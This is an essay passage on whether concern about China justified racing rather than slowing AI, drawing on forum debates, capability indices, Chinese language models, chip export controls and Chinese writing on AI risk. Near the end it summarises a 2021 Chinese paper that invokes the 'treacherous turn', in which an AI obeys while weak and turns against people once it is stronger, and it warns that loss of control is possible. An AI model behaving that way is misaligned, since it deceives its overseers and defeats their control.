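By 2021 Karnofsky was worried that arguments about rivals were crowding out arguments about safety. That September he described two ways of thinking about the arrival of very powerful AI. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who develops it, so a person might try to speed up AI in less authoritarian countries or help a company whose leaders seem wise. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that everyone rushes to build something nobody can control, so a person should work on alignment, encourage cooperation and reduce the pressure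 to compete.

He thought people would overrate the competition frame for poor reasons. In his view, people find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, and they are too confident about which side is good. The frame also justifies work that is lucrative and interesting in itself, such as founding or joining an AI company.

The last point doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An engineer who sincerely fears Google or China has a reason to take a well-paid job on a fascinating problem, while the opposite view might be a reason to resign. Within months, OpenAI's founders went from fearing Google to debating salaries. Karnofsky's observation does not show that they were wrong about Google, but it is a reason to examine the competition argument more closely, despite its popularity.

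Karnofsky did not dismiss the question of who builds AGI, and in 2022 he was still weighing the danger of haste against the danger of a less careful rival. For his purposes, it made no difference whether that rival was in China or San Francisco.

### The forum threads of 2022

lc's post of April 2022 compared persuading AGI researchers to stop with Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which included sanctions, sabotage and attempts to persuade scientists to defect. Even if Iran would eventually get the bomb, lc argued, Israeli strategists regarded each day without it as worth having. The post's title asks for a "containment strategy", and the people to contain were researchers at DeepMind and other Western laboratories.

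Although the analogy compared Western AI companies to a hostile foreign state, most of those who objected asked about other companies rather than an actual foreign state. One pointed out that Iran had a limited stock of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI had an endless supply of researchers who could retrain, laboratories that would hire them, and chips. He suggested persuading the second-tier laboratories to take safety more seriously, which would give the leaders more slack. lc answered that the important insights came from a few teams such as DeepMind, which published them. lc conceded that delay would no longer work once there were few secrets left and anyone could build AGI for between one and ten billion dollars.

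Another reader wrote that organisations all over the world were developing AI and that the first system would probably determine the outcome, so one way to prevent an unfriendly AI was to build a friendly one sooner. lc replied that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence benevolent, even in theory, so no one could win that race. A third reader called AGI research a "national interest" that a handful of amateurs could not obstruct. lc asked why he thought Congress or the State Department was so committed to AGI when private companies were doing most of the work.

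The clearest mention of China came from a commenter who thought a halt was possible. The commenter wrote that governments could stall AGI research for a long time with enough political will, "not only in the West but in China as well", and that an alarming but survivable accident with a weaker system might create that will in both places. A reader who had been thinking along the same lines for about two years warned that trying to cause such an accident could backfire.

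Some of the proposals in the thread would have restrained China too, whether or not that was intended. One commenter answered the worry about "evil players" by saying that terrorists do not have nuclear bombs because governments guard the materials. He wanted graphics chips treated the same way, with a limit on how many any person or company could buy. Another wanted to break up Google and Meta, which he held responsible for most advances at the frontier. He did not discuss Chinese companies, which the breakup would have left untouched.

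lc also described an hour's argument with members of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. Many of them already believed that AGI was dangerous. By lc's account they had justified their work on the ground that somebody else might do it anyway, and some admitted by the end to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive results. This was the China objection's reasoning without China, and they had used it to defend releasing technology to everyone, including China.

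The replies to *Slowing down AI progress*, the August 2022 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, are easier to date than the comments on lc's post because one of them linked to Alexander's essay as a discussion "from a couple of days ago". Other replies suggested funding investigative journalism, supporting groups that campaign for treaties, and creating a federal agency for advanced AI. One person proposed studying earlier cases of restraint, including the ban on biological weapons, the rules on editing human embryos, and the Antarctic Treaty, which had slowed competition between countries while letting scientists keep working together. Another said it would also be useful to study verification, and quoted "Trust, but verify."

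Nobody in that discussion mentioned China, although Alexander's essay was linked. Some participants suggested treaties, so they understood that other countries would have to take part. One commenter doubted that anyone could do much to slow AI but gave no reason.

Readers of the essay raised practical difficulties that would exist in any country. One asked how a government could write a rule against AGI that spared harmless machine learning when nobody knew how to make an AGI. The same reader pointed out that nuclear inspectors can look for radioactive material, but AI has no equivalent. Another thought AI research would be much easier to hide than nuclear work, even at a known company. The closest thing to a patriotic argument was one commenter's joke that the message most likely to catch on was "we must build AGI double-quick", before "nefarious commies" could impose their own values.

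In a separate warning that May, Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reminded forum readers that scientists had believed they were in races that were not happening.

### China or a careless American company?

Counting the cases gives a rough answer. The last column of the table shows whether an American law could have restrained the developer people were worried about.

| Date | Who made the argument | Feared developer | What it justified | Within reach of American law? |
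|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | Founding OpenAI | Yes |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Higher pay for recruits | Partly, through Google |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman | China | Turning OpenAI into a company | No |
| 2017, as alleged in 2026 | Altman | China | A request for government money | No |
| April 2022 | Commenters on lc's post | Meta and other laboratories | Leaving DeepMind's researchers alone | Mostly |
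| August 2022 | Alexander | Facebook, then China | Not campaigning for a slowdown | Facebook yes, China no |
| December 2022 | Grace's friends, as she reported them | "The other side" | Not slowing down | Depends on the side |

American or American-owned companies appear as the rival more often than China does, and earlier. Yudkowsky, too, used Facebook as his example of who would destroy the world if the careful companies stopped. Before 2022, the documented appeals to China come from OpenAI's leaders, who used them to support raising money or changing the company's structure. They were not arguing against a campaign for a slowdown in those exchanges, because nobody was proposing one to them.

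The count is too small to support a percentage, and it probably understates China's importance. lc was asking individual researchers to resign, which led readers to think of other Western laboratories. China becomes the harder problem when people consider a law, as in Alexander's essay. The people most likely to have considered one were policy staff in Washington, who mostly talked in private, and few of them had any reason to comment on LessWrong.

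## How capable Chinese AI was

A law that slowed American laboratories would give China the lead only if Chinese laboratories were close enough to overtake them while it was in force. Between 2017 and 2022, the evidence available on this question included a Chinese government plan, competing assessments by Western analysts and, from 2021, several large Chinese language models.

### The plan of July 2017

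The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) soon made it available in English. The plan called for China's AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The targets for the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030.

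According to the plan, China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The strengths listed in the plan included second place in the world for papers and patents, and a lead in speech and image recognition.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) included somewhat different views from the plan's translators on how seriously to take it. Rogier Creemers said the Moon landing had one clear objective, while the plan looked to him more like a list of wishes for Santa, with little about how to achieve them beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy, but he also expected considerable resources to follow. Elsa Kania was more impressed by the detail and the funding, and thought China might surpass the United States.

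Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the government's AI targets partly reflected the influence of the science ministry, which was losing power and wanted to stay relevant. They expected private companies to lead, because the companies had the data and could pay for talent. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

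### How Americans read the plan

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, summarized the Chinese government's AI plan at a conference in Washington. He said the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented this summary of the government's goals as Schmidt's own forecast.

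Schmidt had already exaggerated the plan, which asked only for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025. His own forecast was milder. When an audience member asked about the next five years, he said he assumed the American lead would last that long, with the two countries possibly level at the end, according to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He was also asking for a national strategy, more money for research and easier immigration for scientists.

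The alarm spread anyway. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told Clark (2017), in *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*, that Schmidt's speech had reminded him of Khrushchev promising to bury the West. Two professors who had advised on the Chinese plan also used the word "Sputnik" to describe AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. Each side described the other's progress as a shock that had made it pay attention. Americans had overestimated a rival before, in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, but that episode does not show how good Chinese AI was.

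### Ding's index of AI potential

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) tried to quantify China's AI capability using four drivers of progress: hardware, data, research, and a commercial AI industry. For each driver, Jeffrey Ding averaged figures for a country's share of the world total. He then averaged the four results with equal weight, so a score of 100 would mean complete control of the technology.

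| Driver | What he measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial industry | Number of AI companies; total investment; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
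| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

On this measure, China had about half the AI capability of the United States. It led only in data, which Ding estimated from the number of phone users because he could not find comparable figures for data itself. He also tested a claim he attributed to Baidu's chief operating officer, that data would outweigh everything else. He wrote that the two countries' scores would be equal only if data mattered more than four times as much as each of the other drivers, but his figures give a ratio of about 5.2.

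The index is rough, as Ding acknowledged. Estimates of investment in Chinese AI ranged from $2.6 billion to $9.6 billion. Using the higher estimate, and the American figure from the same source, raises China's score from 17 to about 19 and leaves America's at 33. The choice to measure data by the number of phone users matters more. That number is some guide to the data available for an app that recommends videos, but a language model learns mostly from text on the web, much of it in English. Leaving data out of the index puts China at about 16 and the United States at about 42.

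According to the same report, China had about 39,000 AI researchers to America's 78,000, and a quarter of them had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half in the United States. None of the ten largest Chinese chip-makers specialised in graphics chips, whereas four of the ten largest American ones did. Domestic production met less than 13% of China's demand for integrated circuits. Ding thought that catching up in hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". But Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world.

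Ding argued that China's AI planning began before the State Council plan. Local governments and companies had started earlier, and Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. He also argued that Beijing did not direct everything, because ministries, companies, universities and cities were pursuing their own interests. State money did not always work well, and none of the 911 government-backed investment funds had yet made a successful exit from an investment. Ding rejected two other common beliefs, that China was winning an AI arms race and that nobody there discussed the ethics and safety of AI.

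The China objection depends on how many months or years behind China was, which a score of 17 against 33 does not measure. A country with half the resources may be one year behind or ten, depending on how fast it can copy. Ding's index also covers every use of AI, from face recognition to chess, and in 2018 hardly any of the activity he counted was aimed at AGI.

### Talent and chips

In June 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. He argued that America had structural advantages in the quality of its research and researchers, and in the chips and software on which the rest of the industry builds.

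The Georgetown centre supported his view on chips. Khan and Flynn's 2020 proposal to keep China dependent on democracies for the most advanced chips relied on the fact that making them requires machines that only a few firms can supply, mostly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Even if China spent heavily on chip factories, it would still need equipment from those firms.

The centre's research on talent was less comforting for Americans. In 2021 Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with about 40,000 at American universities. But many of the best Chinese researchers were working in America, and the centre had earlier found that the great majority of Chinese students who took AI doctorates in the United States were still there five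 years later. America's advantage in talent depended on its visa policy and on Chinese salaries, either of which could change much faster than chip-making equipment.

### The case that China was catching up

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China and an investor in Chinese start-ups, made the best-known case for Chinese success. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018) summarised his book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, as predicting that China would overtake the United States within a decade. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, he told a university audience that this could happen in as little as two years.

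Lee believed that the era of great discoveries in AI was over and that success would now go to whoever applied them best. Fortune (2018) reported him saying that countries were racing to "implement faster and better", not to invent. China had a vast population that used phones for much of daily life, which produced a great deal of data, and thousands of capable engineers and entrepreneurs to use that data.

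In the book he scored China and America separately on four waves of AI. He expected China to lead in two of them after five years, internet services and perception, which includes recognising faces and speech. In self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, where America led by 90 to 10, he expected China to draw level. In business uses, such as assessing loans, he expected America still to lead by 70 to 30.

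Lee was describing a contest for customers, so he could have been right about every wave without supporting the China objection. Leading in payment apps does not by itself put a country ahead in building AGI. If AGI needed new discoveries, by Lee's own account the inventors had the advantage, and he placed most of them in America. If it mainly needed scale, chips mattered more than phone users.

Schmidt chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, and Work was his deputy. The commission worried about research and weapons as well as business. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to become the world leader in AI within a decade if current trends continued. A Belfer Center paper also said China was on course to overtake America "in the decade ahead", but insisted that a national effort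 could prevent it.

Both of these forecasts that China would catch up came with a plan to prevent it. The commission wanted the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI and to keep America at least two generations ahead in chips, a goal that made sense only if America was ahead and could stay there. Nobody on either side of the argument claimed that China already led in the most advanced research, and those who were alarmed usually thought it would need another five to ten years.

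### The large Chinese language models

After GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, Chinese laboratories began publishing large language models of their own, which gave a more direct way to check how capable Chinese AI was. The press could compare models by their number of parameters, the adjustable strengths of the connections in a neural network. GPT-3 has 175 billion. By that count, China caught up within a year and then moved well ahead.

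| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | About 5 × 10²² |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | No reliable figure |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 260 billion | No reliable figure |
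| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | About 3.1 × 10²³ |

The last column is harder to fill in but more informative. A developer trains a language model by showing it text, one word fragment (or "token") at a time, and adjusting the parameters after each batch. For an ordinary model, this takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to run the text through the network and four to work backwards through it and calculate the adjustments. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³, operations.

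Huawei gave PanGu-α more parameters than GPT-3 but stopped training it after roughly 40 billion tokens, which works out to less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute. Most of the scores Huawei published were for much smaller versions of the model, which it compared with each other and with an earlier Chinese model.

Headlines correctly reported that Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But the two counts are not comparable, because the Beijing academy had built a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Google had published a model of the same kind with 1.6 trillion parameters that January, and few people took its size as evidence that Google was far ahead of OpenAI. The academy claimed record results on nine benchmarks but did not describe the complete system in enough detail for outsiders to check how good it was.

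Baidu reported that ERNIE 3.0 Titan beat the best previous systems on 68 sets of language tests. Most of the tests were in Chinese, and GPT-3 was trained almost entirely on English text, so the results were little help in comparing Chinese and American AI.

GLM-130B is the best evidence because its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens, split evenly between Chinese and English, and evaluated it on tests also used for GPT-3. On MMLU, a test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, it answered 44.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. It was also about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-3 at predicting the last word of a passage. On Chinese tests, it did far better than ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters. The GLM-130B team chose and ran the tests itself, but it released the model, so others could repeat them.

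So a Chinese laboratory matched GPT-3 about 26 months after OpenAI described it, using about the same amount of compute. By then American and British laboratories had moved beyond GPT-3. In March 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and which scored about 67% on the same 57 subjects. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model, which was trained with a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text.

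This puts the lag in language models at roughly two years in 2022. It could have been shorter, because Chinese laboratories may have had unpublished models, and perhaps nobody had tried very hard to copy GPT-3 exactly. It could also have been longer, because OpenAI had finished training a first version of GPT-4 by August 2022 but had not told the public. Schmidt had guessed that the countries might be level after five years, but they were not level when the five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

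### Following a leader that stops

Chinese AI mostly followed Western work in those two years. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) reported Ding's observation that Chinese speakers translated nearly all major Western developments immediately, while few people translated Chinese developments for Western readers. GLM-130B's developers trained it on 768 A100 chips made by the American company Nvidia.

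If China was following, a Western slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new ideas to copy and would have to develop their own sooner. This weakens the China objection but doesn't remove it, because a follower can keep advancing until it catches up.

Suppose China is two years behind and Western laboratories stop altogether. Chinese laboratories would need two years to work through what the West has already done, much of it published. After that they would have to make their own discoveries. If they did this at half their previous speed, getting one year's worth of progress beyond the old Western frontier would take another two years, so they would be clearly ahead after four years rather than the three it would take at full speed. A halt of eighteen months would not let them catch up, but it would shrink the Western lead from two years to six months.

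A Western slowdown would have slowed Chinese laboratories more if Western laboratories had also published less, because Chinese laboratories would have had more to rediscover. It would have slowed them less if the West had only stopped training new models. Nvidia would still have had better chips to sell, and China might have got them more cheaply because American laboratories were buying fewer. China's dependence on foreign chips would have limited it only if the sellers had been willing to stop selling to it.

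### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the American government restricted sales of some advanced computer chips to China. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that America could no longer just stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The Commerce Department's new rules covered chips that exceeded set limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. That speed matters because a large language model does not fit on one chip, and thousands of chips have to pass results to each other throughout training. Exporters now needed a licence for Nvidia's A100 and its faster successor, the H100, and could expect the department to refuse it. The department also restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips and barred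 Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. GLM-130B's developers could no longer have legally bought the chips they had used that spring.

Nvidia got around the limits by reducing the data-exchange speed of its chips to just below the threshold. It sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. Chinese companies therefore had a year to buy chips nearly as good as the restricted ones, and they had already stockpiled others.

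The controls came two months after Alexander's essay and slightly weakened the part of its argument about China. He had treated Chinese progress as something American policy could not affect, but the controls were a unilateral American policy that aimed to slow Chinese AI and did nothing to slow American AI.

### What happened to the gap

Ding, Helen Toner of the Georgetown centre and the researcher Jenny Xiao returned to the question in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. They thought Chinese language models lagged well behind and depended heavily on American research, and they wrote in the subtitle that regulating AI would not set America back in the race. That September Ding told a Senate committee that China was also slow to adopt technologies similar to AI, such as cloud computing and industrial software. The South China Morning Post quoted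 him as saying that China's adoption rates "lag far behind the US". This cast doubt on Lee's belief that China's strength lay in putting inventions to use.

The gap then narrowed. DeepSeek, a small laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, and on mathematics and programming tests it came close to o1, a model of the same type that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had altered to get under the limit. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that Ding had testified to six years earlier, told an audience in Washington in May 2025 that the Chinese were "doing better than we think they are". In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government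 body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months, based only on cyber tasks. The gap may differ in other kinds of work.

These later findings are consistent with the estimate of a two-year gap in 2022, since the gap could have narrowed afterward, but they count against the view that the lead was permanent. Ding's 2018 report already showed some of the reasons it shrank, especially how quickly Chinese researchers replicated new algorithms. Other reasons would have been hard to foresee, including the weakness of the first chip controls and the emergence of a leading laboratory that few people in the West had heard of.

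### An accusation on LessWrong

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, accused the community of having been confidently wrong about Chinese AI and of refusing to admit it. The post listed bad predictions. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries", and another forum member had written that China had neither the resources nor the desire to compete over AGI. The post also asked how many readers had supported a pause because they thought only Western laboratories mattered.

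One reader agreed that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and that they had been surprised when Chinese companies gave their models away. But the reader thought the author had also slipped in the claim that slowing the West was pointless because China would not follow, and that events had not proved it.

Leahy replied that when he made the remark, about two years earlier, only Americans had been stoking a race to AGI, and that others had since joined in. He compared the criticism to blaming someone in 2008 for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. He said he had updated his view, and that the world had got worse in the way he had been trying to prevent. A commenter called garrison objected that his own quoted words weren't a prediction. They pointed out that a 793-page report by a congressional commission contained no evidence for a commissioner's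 claim that China was racing towards AGI. He added that DeepSeek's models had not moved the frontier, although they may have made it cheaper to reach.

Another reader defended the old view, arguing that China lacked compute, that its government valued stability and control, and that the country was following fast, "which I think everyone expected". The author answered that China was now publishing some of the best models in the world and had found ways around its shortage of chips. Someone else admitted that before DeepSeek, the most accurate prediction would have been that some little-known Chinese laboratory would do something great.

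Someone also pasted a passage into the thread claiming that China had never been noticeably behind, since the academy's Wu Dao 2.0 had more parameters than any other model when ChatGPT came out.

The author's objection to Leahy's remark was fair, because the remark was too sweeping even as a description of 2023. Leahy's comparison with the recession doesn't fully justify it, since people who campaign for a pause lasting many years need to know what China will be able to do when the pause ends, as well as when it starts. But the list mostly covers the period after ChatGPT, so it does little to show that the AI safety community of 2015–2022 ignored China. The evidence that community had, from Ding's index to GLM-130B, indicated that China was behind.

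### Light rules and a full stop

In late 2025, while Congress and state legislatures were debating AI safety bills, Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten how much of its lead over China America would lose to safety rules. The best known bills would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

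He estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. He then estimated how much the safety rules would cost. Two non-profit groups, METR and Apollo Research, were already testing models for dangerous abilities, on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's next big training run to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise this to about 1%. With another 1% for the rules campaigners hoped to get next, such as outside audits, America's advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

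By his own conversion rate, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each further tenfold step is worth the same, a 2% loss is worth three to six days.

He compared this with selling China advanced chips, a policy some opponents of safety rules favoured. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no chip smuggling, about 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed the sales. At his conversion rate, a fall from 10 times to twice would shorten America's lead by eight to seventeen months.

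Alexander also thought safety rules might help America in the race, since a company required to guard its models against theft would also be guarding them against Chinese spies. But he conceded that the Chinese threat might become a relevant reply, perhaps in the 2030s, if China had solved its chip problem and campaigners were asking for rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's individual points but rejected his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in his newsletter Strange Loop Canon, he argued that Alexander had counted only the direct financial costs. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thought they strained the business far more than that percentage suggests. Rules lead to meetings, approvals and caution, and they may put off the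 young researchers that laboratories most want to hire. They also tend to grow, as financial rules did after 2008 and aviation rules did after the attacks of 2001.

Krishnan was also unsure that China would remain content to follow. The head of DeepSeek said that he believed in superintelligence, and the Chinese government had often redirected huge sums when it saw an opportunity. Krishnan thought the effect of a rule depended on how powerful AI became. If AI stayed a useful but ordinary technology, losing the race would mean becoming like Europe, which he thought was "not that bad", but if it became something like a god, the loss would be permanent.

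His argument about friction is plausible, but he gave no figure for it. If rules slowed American research by 10%, far more than Alexander allowed, the American lead would shrink by a little over a month each year. A lead of one to two years would last between ten and twenty years, and a lead of four to seven months would last three to six years. Anyone proposing such rules in 2026 would have to take that loss seriously, but there would still be years in which to repeal them.

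Neither writer defended a halt by America alone. Alexander noted that most people who want to stop AI development want a treaty that also binds China, and he quoted the campaign group Pause AI to that effect. A halt by American laboratories alone would use up more of their lead than light rules would. If it lasted a year, it would use up between half and all of the lead he described in 2025. If the lead were only four to seven months, Chinese laboratories would have time to catch up during the halt, and would then have to continue without anyone to follow.

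## What was known of Chinese attitudes to AI risk

Chinese writing about AI risk can help show whether a Chinese developer would be more careless than a Western one, but it reveals little about what China's government would do with a powerful AI it could control. Before ChatGPT, an outsider could look at what Chinese scientists wrote, the documents officials issued and what laboratories did. These did not always match. For example, a scientist could publish a warning about AGI while running a laboratory that trained the largest model it could afford.

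Chinese writing on AI risk is harder to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety", usually protection from accidents, and "security", protection from deliberate harm. A document about the *anquan* of AI may deal with machines that escape human control, or with hackers, leaked personal data or politically unwelcome posts.

### What scientists wrote

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015, soon after the English edition. That February, a translation of American blogger Tim Urban's long essay on superintelligence, which drew heavily on Bostrom, spread widely on WeChat. In *Singularity Theory*, a column for the China Computer Federation's magazine, Wang (2015) complained that Urban had mixed scientific fantasy with hand-drawn charts that had no sources or real data. William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the idea was science or junk. Many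 Western researchers were just as dismissive. Andrew Ng, the American scientist who ran Baidu's research from California, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The argument also reached newspapers. Two days before the State Council released its AI plan, Wenhui Forum (2017) printed *AI: Sprinting for Originality While Applying the Ethical Brakes*, a debate in Shanghai between two humanities scholars and two scientists. One of the scientists, Wei Hui, thought people had seriously underestimated how complex human intelligence was. Yu Hai, on the other side, said AlphaGo had wounded human pride as Copernicus and Freud had, but even he thought AI could still do very little.

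In January 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream researchers had never aimed at "strong AI" and that progress with existing methods would not automatically produce it. Even if it became possible, he wrote, serious researchers should not pursue it, because a machine with a mind of its own and abilities beyond ours would threaten human survival.

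Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, replied in the next issue. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) summarised his view that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. So by early 2018 readers of China's main computing magazine had seen one leading scientist argue against pursuing AGI and another disagree.

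Zhou's warning was narrower than it sounds, because he defines strong AI by consciousness. According to the Jiangsu Association of Higher Education's *Summary of the 2026 Forum on General AI Education in Universities* (2026), he was still telling teachers this year that greater capability alone does not bring a system closer to strong AI. Someone could follow his advice and still build a machine that outperformed people at every kind of work, as long as it was not conscious. The AI safety community feared any machine that capable, whether or not it was conscious.

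Other prominent Chinese thinkers discussed the subject in 2018. In *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, Ding translated a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who took superintelligence seriously as a threat to human existence. Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision, told the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that some people saw AI as an angel and others as a devil (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Senior politicians had therefore at least heard of the worry.

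### The paper of 2021

The paper that summarised Huang's view is the clearest Chinese statement of the risk during these years. Huang was one of its seven authors, and he ran the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, the month the paper came out. Another author, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018 and directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, Baidu's partner in building ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The paper's Chinese edition lists it as part of an AI safety project commissioned by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government.

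Liu and colleagues saw three sources of danger in AGI:

- Developers cannot explain why a model does what it does, so they cannot be sure what it is aiming at.
- Algorithms and hardware fail, and hackers can exploit them.
- A system that becomes conscious and redesigns itself may pass beyond human understanding and control.

They then borrowed Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine obeys people while it is weak and stops once it has surpassed them. They argued that people therefore cannot judge how reliable an AGI will be later from its behaviour in early tests. They wanted developers to choose its motives in advance, but found problems with each of Bostrom's methods for doing this. A machine told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles, and nobody could write a rule for every situation. If AI ever reached an intelligence explosion (a rapid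 series of self-improvements), they wrote, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

Unlike Zhou, who wanted researchers to avoid the problem, Gao and Huang wanted them to solve it and continue. They recommended a "controlled intelligence explosion", common technical standards, international cooperation and training for more AGI specialists.

Liu and colleagues also admitted that Chinese research on AGI safety lagged the international frontier, and that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe. This is some of the best evidence that Chinese developers would be less careful, because it comes from people who ran Chinese laboratories. Academics who describe a gap usually hope for funding to fill it, but it would be odd for them to invent one that reflected badly on their own institutions.

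Heads of Chinese laboratories cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and American universities. They were therefore reading at least some of the Western safety research that a delay would allow more time for.

### What officials issued

Ding noted in 2018 that the State Council's AI plan included the government's first proposals on AI safety. The council promised initial laws, ethical norms and means of "security assessment and control" by 2025, but gave no further details. Official bodies supplied some of those details over the next five years.

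Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work on the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles included a call for worldwide cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race", similar to the Asilomar principle on race avoidance. They also encouraged continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The principles were not binding, and the Beijing academy had no power to make law.

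The documents below cover the period. The government could enforce only the last two.

| Document | Issued by | On loss of control | On content and social order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Beijing academy and partners | Research on risks from AGI and superintelligence; avoiding a malicious race | Little |
| Governance principles, June 2019 | Expert committee set up by the science ministry | Research to anticipate risks from more advanced AI | Fairness and privacy |
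| Ethical norms, September 2021 | The same committee | People must be able to stop an AI system at any time, so that AI stays under human control | Fairness, privacy and respect for public interests |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022 | The internet regulator and three other agencies | Nothing | Limits on addictive design; a right to switch off personal recommendations; a register of algorithms that can sway public opinion |
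| Rules on synthetic media, November 2022, in force January 2023 | The internet regulator and two other agencies | Nothing | Labels on generated images, voices and video; identity checks on users; a ban on fake news |

Regulators usually write binding rules for products that exist, and in 2022 hundreds of millions of Chinese people used recommendation algorithms, while AGI did not exist. The table therefore does not necessarily show that the government cared about social order and left AGI to philosophers. The register was also useful later, when the regulator extended it to chatbots.

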